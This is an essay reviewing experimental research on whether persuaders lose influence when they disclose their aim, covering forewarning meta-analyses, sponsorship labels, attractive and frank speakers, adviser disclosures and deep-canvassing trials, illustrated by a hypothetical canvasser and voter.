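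The argument has weaknesses. People who learn that a speaker will argue against their view can guess that the speaker wants to change it, so a warning that leaves out the intent may feel just as pushy. The three averages come from different experiments with different messages, and are imprecise enough that a real difference of 0.2 between any two would fit the data. Few of the researchers measured whether participants felt threatened, and Wood and Quinn themselves say the question needs new experiments.

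Hass and Grady argued in 1975 that a warning of persuasive intent makes people resist a message regardless of its topic. Their experiment tried several kinds of warning. Across those that stated or implied which side the message would take, people resisted by 0.41 when the message came immediately and by 0.76 when it came some minutes later. Some of the resistance was there from the start and more may have developed with time, as one would expect if reactance and counterarguing were both at work. However, the comparison groups had only 20 people each.

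If the equal averages carried over to the doorstep, most of the persuasiveness Dana would lose by being open would be lost as soon as she said which side she was on. Adding "I hope to change your mind" would make her only a little less persuasive, because Frank would already have worked out that she was trying to persuade him.

### How much persuasion is left

Most of these comparisons were between warned and unwarned people who received the same message, so they show that a warning reduces persuasion but not whether any persuasion remains. Seven experiments also had a group that received neither the warning nor the message. Compared with that group, people who received both had moved towards the speaker's position by *d* = 0.21.

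This average depends on how one treats the differences between the experiments. Wood and Quinn used a fixed-effects model, which describes only these seven experiments and gives a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.37. A random-effects model treats the seven as a sample of all possible similar experiments, and so allows for real effects that vary between experiments. It gives an average of 0.23, with a wider interval from −0.15 to 0.61. Warned people were therefore still persuaded on average in these seven experiments, but another experiment of this kind could well find no persuasion or even a backlash.

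The two meta-analyses cannot be reliably combined to estimate the share of a message's effect that is retained after a warning. If the message moved warned people by 0.21, and unwarned people agreed more by another 0.38, the effect without a warning would be 0.59, and the share retained would be 0.21 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.36. But the 0.21 comes from seven experiments and the 0.38 from 17, and only five experiments contributed to both. The seven may have used weaker messages or more stubborn participants than the rest.

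Single experiments with all three groups avoid that problem, but they are too small to give a stable estimate. In Fukada's 1986 experiment, warned people were 0.85 closer to the speaker's side than people who received no message, and 0.54 further from it than unwarned people. The share of the message's effect that remained after a warning was therefore roughly 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.54), or 0.6. In a 1974 experiment, Hollander asked first-year students about joining the Peace Corps. The same calculation gives 1.9 for his results, because warned students agreed with the message more than unwarned ones. Both experiments had only about 30 people in each comparison group.

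Forewarning sometimes eliminated persuasion entirely. In two experiments from 1977, Petty and Cacioppo warned students about a speaker's topic and side, then asked them to write down their thoughts before the message. These students ended up about 0.75 further from the speaker's position than students who had received neither a warning nor a message.

### Labels on sponsored content

Marketing researchers have tested a milder warning, the label on sponsored content, on far more people. Eisend and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 278,791 respondents. The labels made attitudes to the brand slightly less favorable (a correlation of −0.11, or a *d* of about −0.22) and had no clear effect on whether people intended to buy the product or act on the message. The effect may be smaller than in forewarning experiments partly because many people overlook the labels, while participants in those experiments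 can hardly miss the warning. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* reviewed 21 studies and found that awareness of such disclosures was rather low.

Labels that explicitly described the content as an attempt to persuade helped readers understand its aim more than other labels did. The correlation between label and understanding was 0.45 for explicit labels and 0.20 for labels that did not mention persuasion. Brand attitudes fell somewhat further with the explicit labels (−0.17 against −0.09), but the difference could be due to chance. In the forewarning experiments, too, naming the intent did not clearly reduce persuasion any further.

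The timing of the label made a clearer difference. Readers' attitude to the brand suffered much more when they saw the label only after the content (−0.35) than when they saw it earlier (−0.05), and the label damaged credibility almost only when it came late. Perhaps readers who learn of the sponsor at the end feel tricked. The early and late labels mostly come from different studies, so something else may explain part of the gap. Still, if Frank is going to find out what Dana wanted, she may lose less by telling him at the door than by letting him hear it from a neighbour.

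### Do people give honest answers after a disclosure?

A disclosed message could look more persuasive than it was if participants gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

In *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior*, Ji (2026) gave 531 people messages about prediabetes, which is raised blood sugar that is not yet high enough for diabetes. Some participants learned that the study's real purpose was to persuade, some got a false explanation, and the rest got none. Those who knew the real purpose said they were more likely to look for information about prediabetes, but they did not look for it more often. Ji attributed their higher stated intentions to their belief that they knew the hypothesis. If Ji had measured only intentions, disclosure would have seemed to help persuasion.

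Other studies have found less evidence that participants try to please researchers. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, researchers told randomly chosen participants what each experiment was meant to show. The participants believed what they were told, but it did not change their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. Political scientists have reported similar results from online survey experiments, where even paying people to give the answer researchers hoped for had no consistent effect.

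The difference may be due to what the researchers asked. Saying that one intends to read up on a health risk is easy and sounds responsible, whereas changing one's answer about a moral dilemma to suit a stranger is odder. In a forewarning experiment, a demand effect could also work in either direction, because a warned student might guess that the researcher wants him to be persuaded or wants him to resist. Later behavior is harder to explain as a demand effect, so Frank's vote would be better evidence than his rating.

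### From laboratory messages to conversations

The forewarning experiments were small, with an average of 95 people in those that measured opinions after the message. They date from before 2000, when Wood and Quinn's search ended. Newer experiments found more resistance than older ones, though Chen and colleagues' extreme results from 1992 may explain part of that trend.

Almost all of the experiments also measured opinions only in the short term. Just one set measured them again two weeks later, so Wood and Quinn could not pool results on lasting effects. Someone who resists a speaker during an experiment might be persuaded later, once the irritation has passed, or might keep rehearsing their objections and become more opposed.

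Every message in the main analyses argued against what its audience believed. That matches the situation of Frank, who starts at three, but a canvasser also meets people who are undecided or already half agree with her. They have less of a position to defend, and we can't tell from these results how they would respond to the same sentence.

The messages were also one-way. Participants read or listened to them, and the speaker never asked what they thought. Resistance was greater with audio and video messages (−0.59) than with written ones (−0.29), but this is weak evidence that people would resist more in conversation, because participants could not reply in either case. Wood and Quinn chose not to interpret the difference.

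Asking people whether they intend to do something can change how likely they are to do it. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When consumers do not recognize "benign" intention questions as persuasion attempts*, showed that this works because people do not see the question as an attempt to influence them. When participants came to believe that the question was meant to persuade, they corrected for its influence if they had enough attention to spare. Dana's questions ask Frank to remember and reflect rather than predict his own behaviour, so they may work differently. But relying more on questions than on arguments does not by itself protect her method from the effects of disclosure.

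In the typical experiment, the warning also came from the researcher, so it gave participants no occasion to credit the speaker with honesty.

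## Can a likeable persuader announce the aim and lose nothing?

Speakers who announce their own aim might fare better, but a well-known 1962 experiment by Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger suggested that persuaders do best when nobody suspects them of having an aim. Participants listened to a recording of two graduate students talking, which they believed was a live conversation in the next room. Those who thought the students didn't know anyone was listening moved further towards the students' opinions than those who thought the students knew, presumably because people who are unaware of an audience have no reason to adjust what they say.

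No speaker in that experiment admitted to wanting to persuade the participants. Those who thought the students knew about the audience could only suspect this aim. In 1965, Judson Mills and Elliot Aronson argued that the harm came from suspecting a hidden aim, and that an attractive speaker might even gain by stating her aim openly.

### Attractive speakers and frank salespeople

Mills and Aronson had a young woman present her opinions to male college students. For some audiences she dressed well and wore make-up. For others she had messy hair, baggy clothes and the trace of a moustache drawn on her lip. With each appearance, she told some audiences that she wanted to influence their opinions and didn't tell the rest. Announcing her aim made the men change their opinions more when she looked attractive, but made little difference when she looked unattractive.

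So if her attractive version had any effect without the announcement, the share retained was above 1. But the result comes from one woman speaking to young men, and Mills and Aronson measured only the opinions the men expressed. Wood and Quinn also say that her announcement was not a warning given before the appeal. Like Frank, her listeners had little time to prepare objections.

Marc-André Reinhard, Matthias Messner and Siegfried Sporer tested the idea in sales in 2006. Attractive salespeople did better when they said openly that they wanted to persuade the customer, while unattractive ones did worse. The researchers found a similar pattern when they varied the salesperson's likeability instead of looks. They measured attitudes to the product and intentions to buy it, which participants could express without buying anything. In *Compliance through direct persuasive appeals* (2008), the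 same researchers studied how attractiveness changes the effect of directness on compliance with a communicator's appeal.

A good reputation can also help a persuader who states the aim, but not in every setting. In *'I Want to Persuade You!'*, Schindler, Reinhard and colleagues (2017) varied whether communicators announced their aim and whether they had a record of social engagement. In an ordinary marketing campaign, the announcement made socially engaged communicators more effective. In cause-related marketing, where a purchase also supports a charity, it made them less effective but helped those without such a record.

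Schindler and colleagues argue that the effect of an announcement depends on the motives listeners attribute to the speaker. A charitable person who openly promotes a product may seem sincere if the product is ordinary, but calculating if it is tied to a charity. If so, Dana's history of volunteering would not guarantee her a good reception, because a shelter campaign is itself a good cause. But a single experiment with eight combinations of conditions is weak support for such a specific explanation.

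### When a stranger announces the aim

Most persuaders aren't strikingly attractive, and strangers have no special reason to like them. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) recorded 49 such ordinary speakers reading a favourable review of a television. About half began with "I would like to convince you to purchase this Smart TV", and the others with "I would like to talk about my experience using this Smart TV". Each of 1,104 online participants then listened to one recording and rated how much they would like to buy the television and how satisfied they would expect to be with it.

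On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.08 without the announcement and 4.70 with it, a difference of *d* = −0.32. That is close to the average loss in the forewarning experiments, although here the speakers announced the aim themselves. The announcement also made the speakers seem less confident. Every group heard a review, so the share of its persuasive effect that remained after the announcement is unknown.

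The two opening sentences differ in more than frankness, however. A speaker who offers to talk about her experience with a television suggests that she has used it, which is a reason to trust her review, and the announcement gives no such reason. Part of the 0.38-point difference may therefore come from this omission rather than from the frankness. Dana would avoid the problem if she announced her aim and also told the story of her brother.

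Van Zant and Berger mainly studied tone of voice. Every speaker recorded the review twice, once in a normal voice and once trying to sound persuasive without changing the words. The persuasive tone raised ratings by 0.20 points on average, about half as much as the announcement lowered them. It helped about as much after an announcement as without one. If the tone worked only because listeners missed it, announcing the aim should have removed the benefit.

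The next table compares this experiment with two others in the same paper. In the first, some participants received a notice that the manufacturer had paid for the review. In the last, speakers reviewed a task in which people guess emotions from photographs of faces.

| What participants heard | Participants | Effect of disclosure (*d*) | Effect of a persuasive tone (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television review, with or without a notice of payment | 713 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
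| Television review, with or without an announced aim | 1,104 | −0.32 | 0.18 |
| Review of the faces task, in the speaker's own words | 1,086 | Not tested | 0.28 |

In the faces experiment, the researchers also asked whether it was obvious that the speaker was trying to persuade. Participants agreed more when they had heard the persuasive tone (4.56 against 4.18 out of 7), so on average they noticed the attempt, but they still liked the task more. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so many participants can't have been sure. The experiment with the announcement is better evidence that the tone still works when listeners recognize the aim, because the speaker stated it outright.

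A further experiment measured what people did by having 1,313 participants choose between the faces task and a similar one with photographs of body postures. Among those who heard a speaker recommend the faces task in a persuasive tone, 81% chose it, compared with 76% of those who heard the same words in a normal voice. The choice was real, but it concerned a few minutes of an online study, and the recordings came from only two speakers.

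Participants rated the persuasive recordings as more sincere than the normal ones (5.61 against 5.10), even though they were more inclined to think the speaker was trying to persuade them. So people can recognise an aim without doubting the speaker's sincerity. Analysis of the recordings suggested that people who were trying to persuade spoke louder and varied their volume more, which made them sound confident. Participants seem to have concluded that the speakers really liked the task. But those who found the speaker pushy were less likely to follow the recommendation, as one would expect from reactance.

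The participants' trust was not entirely deserved. The speakers said they had tried to sound more confident when persuading than when reading normally, and a successful attempt could win them a $50 gift card. Participants who recognised the aim could still mistake put-on confidence for real conviction. If Dana announced her aim in a warm, confident voice, Frank would know what she wanted but might still misjudge how strongly she believed in the shelter.

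### Why frankness might help a speaker people like

One explanation is that listeners take frankness as a sign of honesty. If a speaker volunteers an awkward fact about herself, they reason that she probably isn't hiding a worse one, and they pay attention to what she says. Van Zant and Berger's frank speakers did worse, which counts against this as a general rule. The explanation may hold only when listeners already think well of the speaker. Frank may hear "I hope to change your mind" as a sign that Dana cares about the shelter if he likes her, but as a threat if he doesn't.

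Another explanation is that people want to please someone they find attractive, and they learn how when that person announces an aim. The men in Mills and Aronson's experiment may have had no strong view on the subject, but once the attractive speaker said she wanted to influence them, they knew that agreeing would please her. If this explanation is right, they could have agreed without thinking that she was honest or that her arguments were any better.

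If listeners respond to honesty, the announcement should still help when the speaker will never learn their answer. If they want to please her, it should help most when they answer face to face and less when they answer in private. In that case, it should also help more on questions they barely care about, because they give up little by agreeing. It should help less with Frank, who would have to live with the shelter.

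People may also agree with someone they like without wanting to please them. Chaiken (1980) suggested that listeners use a rule of thumb, "people generally agree with people they like", which they may have learned from experience. If Frank usually agrees with his friends, a likeable person's support for the shelter is some evidence that Frank would support it too if he thought about it. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* describes such rules as most influential when people are unwilling or unable to think hard about a message. When they do think hard, their liking for the speaker can still bias how they judge the arguments. Frank might consider Dana's case carefully and still judge it less critically than he would a stranger's.

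This rule of thumb explains why a likeable speaker could keep some influence after announcing an aim, but not why the announcement would increase that influence, as it did for Mills and Aronson's attractive speaker. It would do so only if listeners learned something from the announcement itself, such as that the speaker is honest or that agreement would please her.

### Is an attractive face like a good conversation?

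Canvassers can't choose how attractive they are, and none of these methods depends on good looks. The experiments on attractiveness matter here only if attractiveness affects listeners in roughly the way rapport does, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

Looks may not persuade people very reliably. *Survival of the Persuasible* (Richards, 2013) reports four experiments, with 951 participants in total, that varied the symmetry of a speaker's face, how masculine or feminine it looked, how closely it resembled the participant's own, and the pitch of the speaker's voice. In some messages the speaker stood to benefit from the proposal, and in others the listeners did. The speakers' characteristics had few effects on attitudes, and those effects were inconsistent across experiments. A slightly more symmetrical photograph is a far weaker cue than a well-dressed woman in the room, so these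 results don't refute Mills and Aronson, but they make it risky to base a general rule on physical attractiveness.

Rapport also gives a listener more evidence about the persuader. After ten minutes, Frank knows whether Dana has let him finish his sentences, whether she remembered what he said about the school, and whether she sneered at his worries. How she treats people who disagree with her bears on whether she is likely to deceive him, and her appearance gives him no comparable evidence. Rapport could therefore protect her from the effects of disclosing her aim better than good looks would.

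However, disclosure can damage rapport, even though it can't change a speaker's looks. Once Frank knows Dana's aim, her patience may look different to him, because she could have been patient in order to win him over. Friestad and Wright described this change of meaning, which applies to behaviour that a speaker can adopt for a purpose. The likeableness experiments by Reinhard, Messner and Sporer are closer to Dana's case than those on attractiveness, but being likeable is not the same as having just spent ten minutes listening to the customer.

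As with the sponsorship labels, timing probably matters. If Dana states her aim at the start, Frank will already have taken it into account if he comes to like her. If she waits until he has told her about his divorce, he may feel that she tricked him into confiding in her.

### Compliance without conviction

Research on financial and medical advisers is another reason for caution about which persuasive effects survive disclosure. Advisers have a conflict of interest when they profit from clients following their advice. Laws or professional rules often require them to disclose this, in the hope that clients will discount the advice by a sensible amount.

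In 2005, Daylain Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated their advice even more, perhaps because they felt that the estimators had been given fair warning. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. Dana might likewise feel free to push harder after she has told Frank what she wants.

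Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later studied people whose advisers stood to gain from their choices. In six experiments published in 2013, they found that disclosing this interest could increase the pressure some people felt to follow the advice, even as it reduced their trust in it. After the disclosure, turning down the advice could feel like refusing to help the adviser or accusing him of bias to his face.

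The pressure fell when a third party made the disclosure instead of the adviser, when people could choose in private, and when they could change their minds later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card had the first of these features, but Dana's sentence has none. Frank hears it from her and then has to rate the shelter from 0 to 10 while she waits.

Dana has no financial interest in Frank's answer, but she has told him that she hopes he will change his mind. If he likes her, he may not want to disappoint her, and he might say five when he still thinks three. Her announcement would then make her look more persuasive without giving him any reason to support the shelter.

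Even a lasting change wouldn't prove that Frank had responded to reasons. He might keep supporting the shelter because he associates it with Dana, whom he liked, while sincerely believing that her arguments had convinced him. A share retained of 1 is compatible with persuasion by argument, by liking or by both. A share above 1 is harder to explain by argument alone, because announcing the aim adds nothing to the case for the shelter, although it may lead Frank to trust what Dana says about the shelter.

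Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying the quality of the arguments. Suppose Dana states her aim on every visit and is equally friendly each time, but gives good arguments to half the households and weak ones to the other half. A month later, people answer an anonymous survey. If support is 8 points higher than in the control group after good arguments and 7 points higher after weak ones, the better arguments added only 1 point, and Dana's manner probably produced most of the increase. If the figures are 8 and 1, people were responding mainly to her arguments.

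Friendliness could still matter in the second case. Frank may listen to a good argument only because he likes the person making it, and then accept it because it is good. If so, a colder canvasser would have less success with the same good arguments, but her weak arguments would fail just as Dana's did.

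## Does deep canvassing depend on people not knowing its aim?

Researchers have tested deep canvassing on thousands of voters and surveyed them again weeks or months later, so these trials provide more evidence about whether persuasion lasts than the forewarning experiments do. It is harder to tell whether the method depends on concealment, because canvassers reveal some things about the visit and withhold others, and voters learn more as the conversation goes on.

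### What a voter knows at each point

In February 2016, Dave Fleischer, whose group developed deep canvassing, knocked on a door in Los Angeles while a reporter watched. A woman called Nancy answered. The New York Times (2016) suggested that a completely honest Fleischer might have told her, "I'm here to make you less prejudiced. It could take awhile." The table shows what he did instead.

| What Fleischer did | What Nancy could tell from it |
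|---|---|
| Said he was talking to voters about an important issue | He was from a campaign or a survey |
| Asked how she would vote on including gay and transgender people in nondiscrimination laws, and how strongly she felt from 0 to 10 (she said 10) | The topic, though a pollster could have asked the same |
| Played her a video of a minister arguing against such a law, then asked for her number again (she said five) | He wanted to know how firm her support was, but his own side was no clearer |
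| Showed her a photo of his transgender friend Jackson, described a waiter demeaning him, and said the laws affirm that transgender people are human | His side, and probably that he hoped she would agree |
| Asked about times when people had judged her unfairly, and talked about feeling different as a child | Nothing new about his aim, unless she recognised a technique |
| Asked whether she saw a connection between her experience and how she wanted to treat transgender people (she did, and finished at 10) | Where his questions had been leading |

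Fleischer did not explain to Nancy how the conversation worked. That morning, his colleagues had warned volunteers about "fake 10s", people who say they oppose discrimination but can be swayed by the other side's appeals. Fleischer told the reporter that voters rarely feel safe enough to describe a painful experience until he has described one of his own. Nancy may have thought that his childhood in a small Ohio town came up by chance.

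At the training session, a staff member playing a nervous canvasser gave her name and organisation, then asked whether the voter had a few minutes to talk about transgender people. She then told the volunteers to "just dive in" instead of asking for permission like that. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's handout, however, recommends asking for consent, so deep canvassers have no single rule about how to begin.

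The canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's immigration trial revealed their side later than Fleischer did. They waited until the voter had talked about her experience with immigrants and a time when someone had shown her compassion before explaining why they supported more welcoming policies. A voter might have guessed sooner if the canvasser named a partner organisation such as the Tennessee Immigrant and Refugee Rights Coalition, though the name of another partner, Faith in the Valley, doesn't indicate a position on immigration.

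The canvassers had also chosen their questions for the effect on voters. For about six weeks before the trial, they tried different questions on voters outside the study. They dropped one about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because they felt it helped voters less than the question they kept to understand what unauthorised immigrants go through. A voter who heard the question the canvassers kept had no way of knowing it had been chosen for its effect.

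By the end of a visit, a voter knows the topic and the canvasser's position, and can easily infer that the canvasser is trying to persuade her. She doesn't know that the canvasser chose the questions and stories because they seemed to work.

The reporter's honest opening would also be a poor test of disclosure, because "I'm here to make you less prejudiced" both states an aim and accuses Nancy of prejudice. Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion partly because giving in would mean admitting they had been wrong, which is why canvassers avoid judging them. If Nancy had closed the door, it would have been unclear whether she objected to the aim or the accusation. "I support this law, and I hope you will too" would disclose the intent without accusing her, though it would leave out that the campaign sees its work as reducing prejudice.

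### What the trials found

The first published study of deep canvassing was fraudulent. In a 2014 paper in *Science*, Michael LaCour, a graduate student, claimed that a conversation of about 20 minutes could turn opponents of gay marriage into supporters. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla hoped to replicate the study with a canvass on transgender rights, but kept finding problems in it. LaCour could not show that he had carried out the follow-up surveys, and *Science* retracted the paper.

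Broockman and Kalla then measured a real canvass in Miami in 2015. Canvassers talked with some voters for about ten minutes about transgender people, and with others about recycling. The 501 voters in the study answered surveys for up to three months afterwards. Prejudice fell more among those who had discussed transgender people, and the difference was larger than the average fall in homophobia among Americans between 1998 and 2012. The method worked equally well whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

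Kalla and Broockman's three later experiments were larger and involved organisations new to the method. The table shows each effect as the standardised difference from voters who had a short conversation about something else, averaged over all follow-up surveys.

| Trial and conversation | Voters reached in the whole trial | Last survey | Support for inclusive policies (*d*) | Reduction in prejudice (*d*) |
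|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, with stories | 2,374 | About 4.5 months | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Immigration, without stories | Same trial | About 4.5 months | Not clearly above 0 | Not clearly above 0 |
| Transgender people, with personal stories and a video | 1,858 | 1 month | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, with the video only | Same trial | 1 month | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Transgender people, by telephone with personal stories | 2,637 | 1 month | 0.03 | 0.05 |

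The doorstep conversations about transgender people had about half the effect of those in Miami. Kalla and Broockman think this was because the partner organisations had less experience.

The immigration trial offers the clearest evidence about what makes the conversations work. In the version without stories, canvassers still corrected misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. The version with stories had an effect of 0.09 on policy views, 0.06 more than the version without. The version without stories may therefore have had a small effect of about 0.03, but the trial was too small to distinguish that from zero.

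The version with stories also lasted longer, an average of 11 minutes compared with five, so the extra time with the canvasser might explain part of its advantage. Kalla and Broockman note that longer conversations did no better in the doorstep trial about transgender people, where the video-only version took about eight minutes and the fuller one more than ten, but they acknowledge that the difference in effect between those two versions is uncertain.

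In all three experiments, voters gave their opinions in online surveys that the researchers presented as unrelated to any canvassing. The researchers looked for signs that participants had connected the two and found none. A voter who had agreed with the canvasser only to be polite would have had little reason to repeat the same opinion to a university weeks later. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain the effects, although it could explain Nancy's final 10.

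In the two experiments on transgender people, the researchers also showed everyone an opposing advert halfway through the follow-up surveys. The effects of canvassing were about the same on questions asked before and after it. But the advert attacked the policy and gave no information about the canvassers, so the experiments didn't test how voters would have reacted to learning that the canvassers had used a tested technique on them.

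Deep canvassing doesn't work on every subject. Fleischer's group also canvassed in support of abortion rights, using a video of a woman who had had an abortion and questions about difficult decisions in voters' own relationships. Broockman told The New York Times that the attempts had "zero effect". If a method doesn't persuade anyone, researchers can't measure how much of its effect remains after canvassers disclose their aim.

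### How much disclosure do these results already include?

The forewarning experiments suggest that naming a side reduces persuasion about as much as stating the aim does. If so, deep canvassing already undergoes most of the reduction that openness would cause, because voters learn the topic at the start and the canvasser's side before the end. The effects in the table already include any such reduction.

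Canvassers close by asking whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind, which comes close to revealing their aim. Voters in the immigration trial then had months to decide that a stranger had manipulated them and return to their old opinion, but on average they did not. The effect on policy views was 0.11 in the first survey, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. We can't tell whether the closing question reduced the effect, because every voter who completed a conversation was supposed to be asked it. Kalla and Broockman expected the question to help by making people put any change of mind into words.

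A difference in timing makes the comparison with the laboratory less reassuring. Warned participants knew the speaker's side before the message began, and they resisted more when they had time to think of objections. Voters in the immigration trial may not have been sure of the canvasser's side until they had told their own stories. Announcing it early could therefore make canvassing less persuasive than it was in the trials. But a canvasser who reveals her side late may already be losing some goodwill, as sponsors did when readers saw the label only afterwards.

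The average laboratory loss, 0.38, is also a poor guide to how much Dana would lose, because it is more than four times the effect of a deep-canvassing conversation. If Dana lost 0.38 from an effect of 0.08, her visit would leave people 0.30 further from her side than if she had stayed at home. It makes more sense to expect a loss in proportion to the effect, since the laboratory messages generally had larger effects to begin with. If Dana kept half of her effect, roughly as the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did, she would still have an effect of 0.04.

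### Does the listening do the persuading?

Deep canvassers emphasize listening. Broockman told Scientific American that the canvasser "does very little talking" and compared her to a therapist, since her skill lies in getting the voter to do the mental work. If that is how the method persuades, disclosure could make it much less effective, because the canvasser's listening might look like a tactic.

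Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested the listening separately. They had professional canvassers talk with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. They randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser listened in the attentive, non-judgmental way that deep canvassers learn.

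The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and both effects were still present five weeks later. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more deeply, but the story was just as persuasive without it. In other experiments published in 2025, good listening made people more open to their political opponents but likewise did not change their political attitudes.

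This fits the results from door-to-door canvassing. In the immigration trial, the shorter conversations left out the stories and had little or no effect. In the video-only conversations about transgender people, only 12% of voters told a story, compared with 69% in the fuller version, but the two versions worked about equally well. In both cases, a story from the canvasser seems to have mattered more than the voter's chance to open up.

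If so, announcing her aim may hurt Dana's chances of persuading Frank less than Broockman's comparison with a therapist would imply. Even if Frank decides her patience is calculated and likes her less, the effect on persuasion might be small, since a better opinion of the canvasser added nothing to persuasion in the video experiment. However, Frank may want to resist a canvasser who seems manipulative, whereas one who listens only moderately well is still an acceptable person to talk to.

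Listening may also help to persuade people by keeping them in the conversation, an effect that a video experiment can't easily detect. People who have agreed to a ten-minute study will probably stay for most of it, but Frank can close his door at any moment. If he stays because Dana takes an interest in him, her listening gives her time to tell the story.

Santoro and colleagues varied the story and the listening but not whether participants knew the canvasser's aim. Kalla and Broockman's three experiments didn't vary this either. We therefore can't tell from these four experiments what share of its effect deep canvassing would keep if canvassers disclosed their aim, but they help predict which parts of it disclosure would weaken.

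### Would the stories survive disclosure?

Kalla and Broockman give several reasons why stories persuade people who resist arguments. People see arguments as attempts to persuade and feel their independence is threatened, but they tend to see stories as entertainment. Stories can also absorb people enough to make them less critical. Finally, stories are harder to argue with. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but there is no equally obvious reply to an account of what happened to one person.

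Disclosure would affect these reasons differently. If Frank accepts Dana's story because he doesn't see it as persuasion, telling him that it is should remove that advantage. He might also become less absorbed in the story if he is waiting for her to ask him for something. But he will still find it hard to dispute that her brother spent the winter in his car.

The video-only conversations are some evidence that a story can work even when it is plainly campaign material. In those visits, canvassers used a phone to show a film in which a transgender woman, a stranger to both canvasser and voter, described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet. Voters could hardly have thought the film came up by chance, as they might with a canvasser's story about a friend. Yet these visits reduced prejudice about as much as those that added personal stories. Voters may still have seen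 the film as information rather than persuasion, so this is not a full test of disclosure.

The immigration trial allows a rough estimate of how much Dana could lose. If her announcement made the stories useless but did no other harm, the conversation would work only as well as the one without stories, with an effect on policy views of about 0.03 instead of 0.09. She would keep about a third of the effect. That share could be near zero, given how uncertain the 0.03 is, and it would be lower still if the announcement provoked a backlash. If people kept responding to the stories despite knowing their purpose, she would keep more than a third.

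### Would the questions survive disclosure?

Experiments by Williams and colleagues show how much less a question can affect behavior once people see it as an attempt to influence them. In the first experiment, the researchers asked students how likely they were to floss, or to eat fatty foods, in the next week. Some students saw only the question, while others also saw a small tag saying that it came from a professional association of dentists or doctors, or from a trade group that stood to gain, such as makers of dental products. A week later, the students reported what they had done.

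| Who appeared to be asking | Times flossed in the week | Times ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (question not asked) | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| No sponsor named | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Professional association | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Trade group that stood to gain | 1.75 | 3.74 |

A separate group of students rated how far each question seemed intended to change their behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.43 with no sponsor, 3.20 with the professional association and 5.89 with the trade group. The more a question seemed intended to change behaviour, the less it worked. With the professional association, the share of the effect retained was about 0.53 for flossing, calculated as (8.30 − 6.41) ÷ (10.00 − 6.41), and about 0.62 for fatty foods. With the trade group, it was 0.25 for fatty foods and −1.3 for flossing, because those students flossed far less than students who had not been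 asked.

These figures are imprecise. The experiment was completed by 205 students, so if the groups were equal, about 35 people answered each version of a question. The researchers also relied on what students said they had done. The trade group's tag revealed a profit motive as well, which might annoy people more than an intent to persuade does. Dana earns nothing from the shelter, so her position may be more like the dentists' association's than the manufacturers'.

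Part of a canvasser's script resembles the flossing question. Fleischer asked Nancy how she would vote, and such a question might influence people without their noticing. But the immigration conversations without stories also asked voters for their views on policy and had little effect, so deep canvassing would probably lose little of its effect if voters knew the question's purpose.

The question about compassion is different because it works, if it does, by getting the voter to remember a real event and see how it resembles somebody else's situation. Suppose Dana tells Frank, "I'm asking who helped you because I think it may change how you see the shelter." He might refuse to answer, or he might still think about the foreman and decide for himself whether the two cases are alike.

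Disclosure might weaken deep canvassing mainly by leading more people to refuse the conversation at the start. About 70% of the voters whom canvassers reached for the longer immigration conversation completed it. If an opening announcement reduced that to 50%, and only completed conversations had any effect, an average effect of 0.08 would fall to about 0.06, even if those who stayed were just as easy to persuade. Dana could avoid some of these refusals by stating her aim after Frank's first rating, once he has begun talking.

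### What a direct test would take

A direct test could use the same design as the immigration trial. One group of voters would have the usual conversation. A second would have the same conversation, except that the canvasser would say something like "I hope to change your mind about this" after the voter's first rating. A third would talk about something unrelated. The researchers would have to count voters who ended the conversation after hearing that sentence. They would also have to keep the follow-up surveys separate from the canvass, because voters might adjust their answers if they knew the surveys were being used to measure the canvasser's success.

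Such a trial would be expensive but possible. A simple comparison would need nearly 10,000 people per group to tell an effect of 0.08 from one of 0.04. Kalla and Broockman's design needs far fewer, because they surveyed people beforehand and adjusted for their existing views. Judging by the precision of their results, about 1,400 voters in each group would have to answer the follow-up surveys. Their trial had roughly 500 per group and began with 217,600 letters inviting people to a survey, so the new one might need well over half a million letters. If canvassers were as effective as those in Miami, and disclosure still halved their effect, about 350 voters per group would be enough.

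Researchers could first test disclosure in video conversations, which would be cheaper. Santoro and colleagues' experiment already separates the effect of the story from the effect of listening, and a new version could have the canvasser state the aim. This might show whether disclosure makes the story less persuasive, but not how many people would close the door on hearing the aim.

### Criticism of the method

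Critics have questioned the ethics of deep canvassing as well as its effects. In *Deep canvassing: persuasion, ethics, democracy and activist public relations*, Demetrious describes how activist groups promoted it before the 2020 US elections as an inclusive way to win Trump voters over to progressive causes. In Demetrious's account, canvassers listen without judgment to avoid making voters feel threatened, as ordinary campaigning may do. Demetrious classes the method as "activist public relations" and proposes that fully understanding its ethics requires a wider discussion of democracy and power.

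That label highlights something a voter could easily miss. Dana seems to be one neighbour talking with another, but an organisation has trained her, tested her questions and chosen which streets to visit. In the immigration trial, the organisations sent canvassers to areas where they expected more hostility to immigrants. Frank might want to know that, even if everything Dana tells him about herself is true.

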